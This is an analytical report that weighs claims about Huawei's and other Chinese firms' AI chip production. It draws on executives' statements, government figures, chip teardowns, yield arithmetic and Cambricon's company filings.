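The Ren interview appeared on the front page of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks. Ren said that Huawei's chips were one generation behind American ones, that connecting many of them could make up for this, and that there was "no need to worry about the chip problem". These were the first comments by Ren or Huawei on the company's advanced chipmaking, according to StratNews Global's *Huawei CEO Admits Firm's Chips Lag Behind US Counterparts*.

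News organizations ran very different headlines about the interview, each accurately reflecting something Ren had said. Lee's story led with Ren's claim of American exaggeration, while AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025) led with the gap between the two countries. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, emphasized Ren's confidence that China could get around the restrictions. Ren may have meant to calm both American officials, who had warned the month before that companies using Ascend chips might violate export controls, and Chinese readers worried about those controls.

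Ren did not say how many chips Huawei made. Even "one generation" is imprecise, because Nvidia used to release a new generation every two years and now releases one every year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by roughly three to four years through 2030.

Huawei's managers sounded bolder in front of customers. In August 2025, Huawei board member Tao Jingwen told a business festival in Guizhou province that Chinese hardware companies should be able to "largely overcome" the bottlenecks that US restrictions had created. Tao also gave a rare hard number. He said, in a speech that Geopolitechs translated, that Huawei's cloud business had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou, with 75.8 EFLOPS of computing power (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second).

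Together, the two numbers work out to about 318 TFLOPS per card, almost exactly the usual 16-bit figure for the single-die 910B and far below the 910C's. Tao was probably describing a site full of older chips, equivalent to about 77,000 H100s. Huawei had presumably installed them over several years, so the total doesn't contradict Kessler's ceiling for 2025, and it doesn't indicate who made the dies.

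Huawei's roadmaps are more useful than its speeches because they commit the company to dates. In September 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented three years of planned Ascend chips and warned that China could no longer depend on the performance of single chips (Li, 2025, *Huawei declares supernode era to eclipse Nvidia within 2 years*). Much of the coverage treated the announcement as a challenge to Nvidia, but McGuire read the specifications and concluded nearly the opposite. At least one of the 2026 chips would be slower than the 910C and have less memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to beat the 910C until the end of 2027. A company trying to impress customers had little reason to invent such a delay, so this part of the roadmap deserves more trust than the company's slogans.

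In September 2026 Huawei moved some of those dates forward. It now expects to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029. The Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, and quoted a consultant who saw the timing as a sign of Beijing's confidence. The consultant may be reading too much into the timing, since Huawei presented its previous roadmap at the same annual conference, also in September.

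Huawei also said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each was a full CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 chips. At two dies per chip and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 960,000 dies. It obtained three times that many from TSMC, so the announcement is consistent with China having made many 910C dies or none.

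The most widely reported of Xu's three further claims at the 2026 conference was that Ascend's share of the Chinese market "should be" larger than Nvidia's. Xu conceded that reliable data on Nvidia's share were hard to find, and Huawei supplied no data of its own, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 still had Nvidia ahead. Xu did not specify the period or unit of measurement, so the claim could still have been right about sales since June, or about revenue. Huawei reportedly expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

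Xu also said that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China, and so had no plans for large-scale sales abroad. Companies often say that demand exceeds supply to promote their products, and the claim could be true whether Huawei made 300,000 chips or three million. It may be a little more informative than usual here, because Xu wanted China to become fully self-sufficient in chips, and a shortage gives Chinese AI companies a reason to ask Beijing for more Nvidia imports. The claim also conflicts with any suggestion that Huawei is about to flood foreign markets.

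Xu's third claim was that Huawei's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, as Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports. Xu lost little by admitting this, because anyone with both chips can measure the difference. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu made the admission while promoting Huawei as a supplier Chinese customers could count on.

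### Chinese government figures

Official Chinese documents can mislead readers even when every number in them is accurate. In September 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a catalogue of Chinese-made equipment that included a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers. The catalogue listed its resolution as 65 nanometres or better and its overlay as 8 nanometres or better. Many commentators misread the overlay figure and announced that China could now make 8-nanometre chips. Overlay measures how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next, while resolution determines how small the features can be. At 65 nanometres, the machine's resolution was well behind that of the imported machines SMIC was already using.

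Readers can make a similar mistake with the ministry's totals for national computing capacity. These totals cover equipment installed over many years, including foreign chips, so they don't measure how many chips Huawei makes. Readers also need to know the number format to interpret them. For example, Geopolitechs quotes IDC's forecast that China would have 1,037.3 EFLOPS of AI computing power in 2025, but doesn't give the format. That capacity equals about 1.05 million H100s if IDC was counting 16-bit operations, or about 524,000 if it was counting 8-bit ones.

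Chinese leaders may not have good figures themselves. McGuire suspects that officials in an authoritarian system have little incentive to tell Xi Jinping how far behind the country is. This is speculation, but if it is right, even sincere statements by China's leaders could overstate the country's progress.

### Nvidia

In September 2025 Jensen Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, called this false and argued that Nvidia's own engineers must know it. McGuire agreed. Huang's phrase was figurative, and he did not offer a measure that an outsider could test.

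Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. It sold $17.1 billion of chips in China in its 2025 financial year, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. In April 2025 it wrote off $5.5 billion after Washington restricted the H20. That August, Nvidia's finance chief said that settling the H20 dispute could bring in $2 billion to $5 billion in one quarter.

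McGuire blames American policy for part of the exaggeration. When Washington banned all chips above a fixed performance level, Nvidia had less to gain from praising Huawei. Once officials began to consider allowing sales of chips slightly better than China's best, Nvidia could use any improvement in Huawei's reputation to argue for selling faster chips to China. This account of the incentive seems convincing, but it doesn't prove that Huang was insincere. An executive who sees customers move to a competitor may well fear it more than outsiders do.

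Huang has also changed position on smuggling, which adds to China's computing power without any help from Huawei. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips, and Albergotti noted that Nvidia said it hadn't heard about this. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. The admission was awkward for Nvidia, which wanted fewer controls, but it revealed little because Kessler had told Congress in July about an indictment over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

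### Think tanks and research firms

Independent analysts have interests too. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he was partly assessing a policy he had helped to run. He acknowledged the uncertainty about Huawei's output but was generous to the government's figure. When Bloomberg reported that Huawei would double production to 600,000 chips in 2026, McGuire inferred that it was making 300,000 in 2025 and said this validated the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. But 300,000 is 50% more than 200,000, which Kessler had presented as a maximum, and Bloomberg's number covered only the 910C.

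Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of export controls. Nvidia replied that the controls had "only fueled America's foreign competitors". Allen's remark supports the controls and Nvidia's supports lifting them, but neither included figures. Three experts also discussed the export decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Think-tank experts like these usually don't sell chips, but their influence depends partly on whether the policies they recommended turn out well.

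Research firms such as TrendForce, IDC and SemiAnalysis sell data and analysis to customers who want accurate forecasts, which is a reason to trust their figures more than a politician's round numbers. But a striking estimate also brings publicity, and clients usually see the method only in outline. In 2025, TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take 40% of China's AI server market that year and imported chips 42%. Readers can check such a forecast against later data if the firm keeps the same definition of the market. Epoch AI publishes more of its reasoning. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and outsiders can change its assumptions about memory to see how the estimate changes.

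The table lists the main claims. The third column describes what each speaker could gain from being believed, but having something to gain is not evidence that the speaker was lying.

| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker stood to gain | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, June 2025 | China makes "probably closer to 200,000" advanced chips | Evidence that his department's controls work | Hardly, without a definition of "advanced" |
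| Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend capacity is "at or below 200,000" for 2025 | Support for the controls and a larger budget | Partly, against later counts of chips |
| White House officials, through an unnamed source, December 2025 | Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 | A case for H200 sales, with a 25% surcharge for the government | Partly, once data for 2026 are complete |
| Moolenaar, December 2025 | China may be unable to make the 910C at scale | A case against H200 sales | Yes, by examining later 910Cs and estimating their number |
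| Ren, June 2025 | Huawei is one generation behind and Americans exaggerate its success | Less pressure from Washington, calm at home | Partly; chip speeds are testable, but "generation" is vague |
| Tao, August 2025 | Huawei has over 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou | Cloud customers | Only with access to the site or its records |
| Huawei, September 2025 and 2026 | New Ascend chips will arrive on stated dates | Orders and government support | Yes, when the dates arrive |
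| Xu, September 2026 | Ascend has a larger share of China's market than Nvidia | Customers and a stronger case for self-sufficiency | Yes, if Huawei states the period and unit |
| Xu, September 2026 | Huawei cannot meet demand in China | An image of popularity, though also a case for imports | Partly, from delivery times and exports |
| Huang, September 2025 | China is "nanoseconds behind" | Permission to sell more in China | No |
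| Huang, December 2026 | Smuggling of Nvidia systems is taking place | Credibility with senators | Yes, through court cases and seizures |
| McGuire, 2025 | Huawei's output is far too low to rival Nvidia's | Vindication of controls he worked on | Partly; the arithmetic is public but Huawei's output is not |
| TrendForce, 2025 | Chinese suppliers will take 40% of the AI server market | Sales of research | Yes, with a consistent definition of the market |
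| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei will make under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | Attention and a reputation for accuracy | Partly; the method is open but some inputs are estimates |

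## What chip teardowns show

Moolenaar's statement that foreign companies made the 910C's main components was better supported than most claims about Huawei, because a laboratory had taken several of the chips apart. In a teardown, engineers open a product, identify its parts and measure structures too small to see with an ordinary microscope. TechInsights of Ottawa and SemiAnalysis, which both sell this kind of analysis, have published the main findings on Huawei's chips.

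### How a laboratory identifies a foundry

A laboratory first needs a sample, and AI chips are harder to buy than phones because they usually come on cards or inside servers that few outsiders can order. The chip in TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* came from a Huawei Atlas 300T card. But for the later 910C, TechInsights (2025) announced only that it had "received" the chip, so readers can't tell who supplied it or whether the supplier chose that particular one for a reason.

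Engineers then X-ray the package, open it and read the markings on the parts inside. A standard report from TechInsights covers these steps and adds a labelled photograph of the die. The markings are most useful for identifying memory. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, described SemiAnalysis' teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. They matched one set of memory dies to a Samsung part number, and traced another memory package to China's CXMT and dated it to week 45 of 2025. A compute die usually carries its designer's markings, so engineers have to identify the foundry from the silicon itself.

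A photograph of the whole die isn't enough to identify the foundry, because a chip's layout mostly reflects its designer's choices. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and the 910B. The 910B had fewer cores and looked quite different, and the headline attributed it to SMIC. TechInsights later found a 910B that TSMC had made, though SMIC may have made others.

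To identify the foundry, engineers cut extremely thin slices from the die and examine them in a transmission electron microscope. In these chips, current flows through thin upright fins, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on or off. Ahmad and Wagner's team cut slices in two directions because each direction shows only every other layer of wiring clearly. Engineers can easily cut in the wrong place. The team aimed one slice at the graphics processor's logic and saw rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unfamiliar kind of logic. An X-ray analysis of the slice's chemical elements showed that they had cut into a neighboring block of memory.

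Finally, the engineers measure the pitch, which is the distance from one repeated structure to the next, and compare the results with a chip whose foundry they already know. Ahmad and Wagner used the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The table compares the G99's dimensions with those of SMIC's N+3 process, which produced the Kirin 9030, and SMIC's older N+2. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give.

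| Dimension, in nanometres | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Wire pitch, lowest metal layer | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Wire pitch, second metal layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |

Gate pitch alone doesn't distinguish N+3 from N6, and the lowest metal layer alone doesn't distinguish N+2 from N6, but the two measurements together distinguish all three processes. A fuller study, such as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, also reconstructs how the foundry printed each layer.

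### The dies inside the Ascend chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart "at least one" of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). The story relied on unnamed people familiar with a report that was not public. It said the discovery suggested China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own. That may well have been true, but the chip was weak evidence for it, because a company with an adequate Chinese supplier might still buy from TSMC if it could, since TSMC's yields are better.

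TechInsights finished its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025 and released them to paying subscribers, and the results became public in October. TSMC had made the compute dies in multiple samples, which also contained Samsung and SK Hynix components and an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the export controls of 2020, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Their statements are compatible with the teardown, because memory can pass through several buyers before reaching Huawei and its markings identify only the manufacturer, not the seller.

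TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology" (Notebookcheck, *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*). TSMC had since halted production and shipments of that chip. It also said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to a longer version of the Bloomberg story in the forum post *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

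TSMC had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as an old one. But it also treated the dies as its own in its reply, which it had little reason to do if it could plausibly deny making them. The reply is therefore stronger evidence of who made the dies than of when. Dies of the same design from the same process look alike whether TSMC made them in 2023 or 2025, so an outsider would need date codes or shipping records to check the date.

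TSMC could make the dies without knowingly supplying Huawei because the order came through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo in 2024. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the diverted die was discovered.

The usual estimate of how many dies Huawei obtained, about 2.9 million, comes from SemiAnalysis' study of the supply chain and could not have come from a teardown. The number is also easy to misreport. Notebookcheck wrote that Huawei had obtained dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, which would be right only if they all went into the 910B, which uses one die. The 910C uses two, so the same dies would make at most 1.45 million of them. Analysts who estimate Huawei's output have to decide how quickly it used up this stock.

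"Multiple samples" is better evidence than one, though how much better depends on the number, which the public accounts of the 910C teardown don't give. Suppose a laboratory tests *n* chips, chosen at random, and finds TSMC dies in every one. The lowest share of TSMC-made chips that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

*lowest plausible share = 0.05^(1/n)*

If a laboratory finds no SMIC dies in three randomly chosen 910Cs, it can be 95% confident that at least 37% of all 910Cs have none. That lower bound rises to 55% with five chips and 74% with ten, so even after five chips, nearly half of all 910Cs could contain SMIC dies. The real uncertainty is larger because nobody samples Huawei's stock at random. Several chips bought from one seller may all come from the same batch, in which case they provide little more evidence than one chip.

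### Narrower wiring than Intel's

TSMC made Huawei's best phone processors until late 2020, when US export controls stopped it. Huawei then had to use Qualcomm processors limited to 4G networks. In late 2023 it returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC manufactured on its N+2 process. Analysts have examined later Kirins for signs of SMIC's progress, partly because SMIC has published no roadmap for this line of processes.

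Before anyone had cut open the Kirin 9030, some observers guessed that it was made with a 5-nanometre process, others with a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* showed that the chip was made with N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology that was still "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*.

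Six months later Ahmad and Wagner published a comparison that made SMIC look much better. The tightest wiring on the Kirin 9030 has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 on Intel's new Panther Lake processors, which use Intel's leading process, 18A. Both measurements are correct, but Ahmad and Wagner themselves called the comparison incomplete and cherry-picked. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that SMIC had overtaken Intel.

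The 32.5-nanometre figure applies to the lowest layer of metal, whose wires mostly make short connections inside a single logic cell. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* explains that Intel has less need to pack these wires tightly because it moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, which freed space on the front. 18A also supports a 32-nanometre pitch, but Intel chose not to use it in Panther Lake. N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into each square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

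A fairer comparison for N+3 is TSMC's much older N6. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6, a difference of about 5%. The difference comes from cell height. In their table of dimensions, the two processes have the same gate pitch, but SMIC's cells are 228 nanometres tall and TSMC's are 240, so SMIC's take up 5% less area. The narrow wiring increases density only by helping SMIC to shorten its cells.

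Density figures can mislead too. Ahmad and Wagner use a standard formula that averages the densities of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a larger storage circuit at 40%. Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 Kirin, according to Epoch AI. Comparing that figure with the 107.7 million for N6 would make SMIC appear to lead by 44%.

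SMIC also pays more for its narrow wires. It can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can't print lines this close together in one step. To make the fins, SMIC appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart, coat their sides and remove the original lines, which leaves twice as many at half the spacing, and then repeat the process to reach 32 nanometres. The lowest wires also seem to need two doublings, while those on N6 need only one. The widths of SMIC's lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which fits this method. The extra steps add to the cost and make misaligned layers more likely.

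The slices can show whether the foundry used one round of doubling or two, but they don't directly show what light it used. The conclusion that SMIC managed without EUV therefore rests partly on what outsiders know about its machines. That conclusion is fairly safe, since a foundry with EUV would have little reason to do a second round of doubling.

Ahmad and Wagner took these measurements from a handful of slices and warn that the smallest ones are approximate. They measured N6's fin pitch at 34 nanometres, while the usual published figure for its parent process is 33. An error of that size wouldn't change a judgement about which foundry made the chip, but it could matter to someone claiming a lead of a few per cent.

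### Large dies on the same process

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, and AI dies are several times larger. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 17 March 2026) argued that the N+3 process would not be viable for AI dies, because it was new, the DUV machines had limits and large dies would have low yields. It said China might continue for reasons of national pride even if the result failed commercially.

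Three days later Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card built around the Ascend 950PR, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950's compute dies on N+3 and that the 950PR was already in mass production that quarter.

TechInsights was right about the underlying problem, and Huawei's design suggests that its engineers thought so too. Epoch AI's illustration, in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, implies the following rule for a die of area *A* with the same density of flaws:

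*yield = 0.7^(A/137)*

A 665-square-millimetre die, as in the 910C, would have a yield of 18%. A 400-square-millimetre die, roughly the size of the 950's dies, would have a yield of 35%, giving about 3.3 times as many working dies from the same area of silicon. These figures are only illustrative, because the 70% is an assumption and describes a chip made on the more mature N+2 process.

A foundry that throws away two-thirds of its dies would struggle to compete with TSMC on price, but Huawei doesn't have to, since it can't buy from TSMC and its Chinese customers have limited access to Nvidia. TechInsights was probably right that AI chips on N+3 would be expensive and wasteful, but wrong if it meant that Huawei could not make them in large numbers. Epoch AI expects more than a million 950-series chips in 2026.

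That judgement depends on the 950's dies coming from N+3, and no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the chip. The closest substitute is a set of software tests on a working 950PR. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) measured how long each core took to fetch data from a series of memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, as they should if the chip contains two compute dies. The tests could confirm the number of dies, but not which foundry made them.

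Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights. Some may exist only for testing or in simulation. Shan and Patel attribute the rest to manufacturing flaws, which force Huawei to sell imperfect dies as lower grades and pair them with weaker memory. This is indirect evidence that many dies fall short of the full design. However, Nvidia also sorts its compute dies into grades, and a list of versions doesn't show how many of each Huawei sells.

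A teardown would be especially useful for identifying the 950PR's memory. Shan and Patel list 128 gibibytes of HBM, and a TrendForce headline describes it as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably a slower type, because a purported image of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. An online image and Huawei's product descriptions can't settle this, but an X-ray and a few cross-sections could. The answer matters for estimates of Huawei's output because China is short of HBM.

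### How far one sample can be stretched

SemiAnalysis' Kirin teardown shows how a single sample can mislead. The 12-gigabyte Kirin 9030 Pro that the laboratory opened had Samsung memory. Among the 16-gigabyte versions, some had Samsung memory and others had CXMT's. A laboratory with only one phone could have reported that Huawei still depended on South Korea, or that it had switched to a Chinese supplier, and been correct only about that phone. Ascend chips could vary in the same way. If SMIC took over production of 910C dies after the TSMC stock ran low, the chips that TechInsights examined in 2025 would not show it.

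Matching a process to a foundry may also become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If both companies use the same process, analysts may no longer be able to tell from a die's dimensions which one made it. An analyst who attributed every N+3 die to SMIC would then miss part of China's capacity.

Press accounts often mix a laboratory's measurements with claims from elsewhere. In October 2026 the research outfit Kurnal Insights took apart Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro拆开后完整展示韬定律* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reported that Kurnal measured two stacked dies of about 120.65 square millimetres. The article's statement that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2 comes from a pseudonymous leaker. Its suggestion that packaging yields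 are low is a guess based on the difficulty of stacking dies and on Huawei's decision to put the chip only in its most expensive phones. A company might also limit a chip to its top phones to give buyers a reason to pay more.

The laboratories also have commercial interests. SemiAnalysis used the Kirin report to launch its new laboratory, invited readers to commission teardowns and criticized TechInsights for underinvesting in equipment. The surprising comparison with Intel was a better advertisement than a finding that SMIC had matched an old TSMC process. TechInsights sells subscriptions and keeps most of its measurements behind a paywall, so outsiders often have to rely on a short summary or a news story.

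But the rivalry between the two firms also makes their main finding more credible. Each would have gained from catching the other in a mistake, yet both concluded that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process. This kind of check is less likely for AI chips, because SemiAnalysis plans to publish some of its teardowns for free but to focus on data-centre hardware in its work for paying clients.

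In October 2025, the same month as the news about the 910C, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, which it uses to restrict foreign organizations' dealings with China. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and the listing isn't evidence that TechInsights was wrong about the dies, which TSMC had recognized as its own. The firm still obtained a Mate 80 Pro Max and published its findings on the phone's Kirin 9030 chip by 11 December. But phones are easier to obtain than AI chips, and the listing may discourage people who could supply an Ascend 950.

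## Company filings and trade data

Teardowns can show who made a chip, but not how many exist. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer smaller than Huawei, provides one of the country's few official counts. Its shares trade in Shanghai, so it has to publish figures that Huawei can keep private.

### Why filings carry more weight than speeches

Cambricon's directors and senior managers guarantee that the contents of its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), are true and accept individual and joint legal liability for them. An outside accounting firm audited the accounts and gave a clean opinion. About two weeks before the annual report, the company published unaudited results in *2025年度业绩快报公告* (2026). Revenue was 6.497 billion yuan (roughly $900 million) in both documents, so the audit did not change the figure.

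Companies make stronger promises about accuracy when they are raising money. In Cambricon's *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), a prospectus for new shares, the directors and managers accept joint liability to compensate investors for false statements. The same page states that neither China's securities regulator nor the Shanghai exchange vouches for the contents. The main deterrent is therefore the penalty if someone discovers a lie, though executives still risk more by lying in a prospectus than by exaggerating at a conference.

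An audit covers the financial statements, including figures such as revenue and inventory. Chinese companies normally put the table of units produced and sold in management's discussion of the year, which the directors are responsible for but the auditor's opinion doesn't cover. Analysts therefore have good reason to check unit counts against revenue.

Filings can also be accurate but leave out what an analyst most wants to know. More than 99% of Cambricon's revenue falls into a single "cloud" category, according to Huanqiu's *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* (2026), and that category mixes chips with complete servers. Cambricon disclosed its largest customer's share of 2024 revenue, but outsiders have to guess who that customer was. The listed foundries SMIC and Hua Hong report their total capacity, which grew 13% in the year to early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition*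 (2026). That total combines wafers for the cheapest chips with wafers for the most advanced.

The largest gap is in Huawei's accounts. The company publishes them annually even though its shares don't trade, but it doesn't report Ascend sales in them. Epoch AI therefore has to combine outside analysts' estimates for Huawei, while it can build its Cambricon estimate from that company's own numbers.

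### From Cambricon's units to AI chips

Cambricon's unit totals include small "edge" chips, which run AI inside devices rather than in data centres. Epoch AI wanted to count only the Siyuan 590, the data-centre chip that brings in nearly all of the company's revenue.

Cambricon reported that production rose 409.84% in 2025, to 127,673 units, and that unit sales rose 201.57%, to 117,436. These figures imply that it produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI treated the 25,000 as sales of the Siyuan 590 and the remaining 13,900 units sold as edge chips. Edge products earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. They earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025, which at the same price is about 7,200 chips. Subtracting those from 2025 unit sales leaves roughly 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

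Epoch AI's estimate is weakest where it treats a production figure as a sales figure. Cambricon's production and sales totals both cover all its products, so the gap between them shows only that it sold 13,900 more units in 2024 than it made, presumably from stock. Some of those units could have been 590s. Other analysts' estimates support Epoch's reading, putting Cambricon's shipments of the 590 that year at 25,000 to 26,000. Press reports also said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000, or 80% of Epoch's total. That share is close to the 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, which many people suspect was ByteDance.

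Errors in the assumptions about edge chips have little effect on the 2025 estimate. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, the estimated number of 590s rises only to 117,436. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, it falls to about 103,000.

Epoch AI also assumes that one unit is one chip, although Cambricon sells servers too. Cambricon's cloud revenue of 6.48 billion yuan averages about 58,800 yuan per unit, just below the 60,000 to 80,000 yuan that the press reported as the market price of a single 590 chip. An eight-chip server would cost many times more, so few of the units can be servers.

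The same check supports Epoch AI's estimate over a higher one. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, more than the company reported producing. That estimate also implies an average price of about 45,600 yuan, which is lower than the price Epoch calculates for 2024, when ByteDance probably had a steep discount.

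Each Cambricon 590 chip counts as 0.26 of an H100, assuming it performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure Epoch AI took from a press article. On that basis, Cambricon's 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100s, compared with Epoch's estimate of 530,000 for Huawei. Cambricon is the best-documented Chinese chip designer, but it accounts for only a small part of the country's output.

Cambricon's inventory is a clue to what it planned next. It rose from 1.77 billion yuan to 4.94 billion during 2025. The company made about 10,200 more units than it sold, but even at full selling price those would be worth only 600 million yuan, less than a fifth of the increase. Most of the rest was probably wafers, memory and unfinished chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* analyzes Nvidia's and AMD's inventories in more detail. It splits them into raw materials, unfinished work and finished goods,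 then divides their value by the estimated cost of the parts in each chip.

### Optimism and caution in the same documents

Companies have different aims in different parts of a filing, and they write the growth sections for people who might buy shares. In the *Annual Report 2025* of Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese chip designer, the chairperson promises to advance "mass production" of its next generation of products and to form "a complete value loop from chips to applications". Neither phrase includes a figure that an outsider could check. Companies also often claim in their prospectuses to be among the leaders in their field, citing a market-research firm they hired. Such a ranking can depend heavily on how narrowly the firm defines the field.

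Risk sections are biased in the opposite direction, because a company that warns of every possible misfortune is safer from lawsuits if one happens. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence that the risk is serious. For example, almost any Chinese AI chip designer could give a warning similar to the one Cambricon (2026) gave in July 2026, in a notice about swings in its share price. Cambricon said that it relies on outside foundries, packaging plants and licensors of chip designs, and that it and some of its subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them.

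But the notice also states that upstream supplies were short and purchase prices had been rising. This description of current conditions is more informative than a list of possible risks. It also fits the growth in Cambricon's inventory and Chinese press accounts, summarized by TrendForce, of supply disruptions in late 2025 and a delay to the company's next chip, the Siyuan 690.

Other designers' disclosures are harder to convert into annual output. Cunningham reports that Iluvatar had delivered about 52,000 chips by mid-2025 and that Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 deployed. These appear to be running totals, so they can't simply be added to Cambricon's sales for one year. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to TrendForce. At Cambricon's average price, that would be about 25,500 chips, but this estimate is unreliable because Moore Threads also sells graphics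 cards for ordinary computers.

The most useful new filings for estimating Huawei's future output may come from the memory maker CXMT, because Huawei needs its HBM. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* predicted that CXMT's listing would probably be the largest by any Chinese semiconductor company. Cunningham reports that its shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, valuing the company at about 500 billion yuan. CXMT now has to publish regular accounts, and at that valuation investors will be looking for news of HBM. But if it reports HBM together with ordinary memory, outsiders will still have to estimate how much of the total is HBM.

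### Reading a customer through its suppliers

A foreign supplier's accounts can reveal activity that its Chinese customers don't disclose. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines that bond one die directly onto another, a step Huawei needs for its plan to stack layers of logic. Besi reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. It repeatedly described Chinese demand as weak through 2024, but China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI.

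China's share of Besi's sales almost certainly rose because Chinese customers were buying more. Besi's total sales would have had to drop by 40% for its Chinese sales to stay flat, and its orders reached a record €250 million in the fourth quarter. It is much less clear that Huawei's partners were the buyers, since Besi sells other packaging machines and "China" includes every customer in the country. Huawei also doesn't plan to use stacked logic in an Ascend until 2030, so the purchases are weak evidence of current AI chip output. EV Group, whose machines bond whole wafers and matter even more to Huawei's plan, is private and publishes no accounts.

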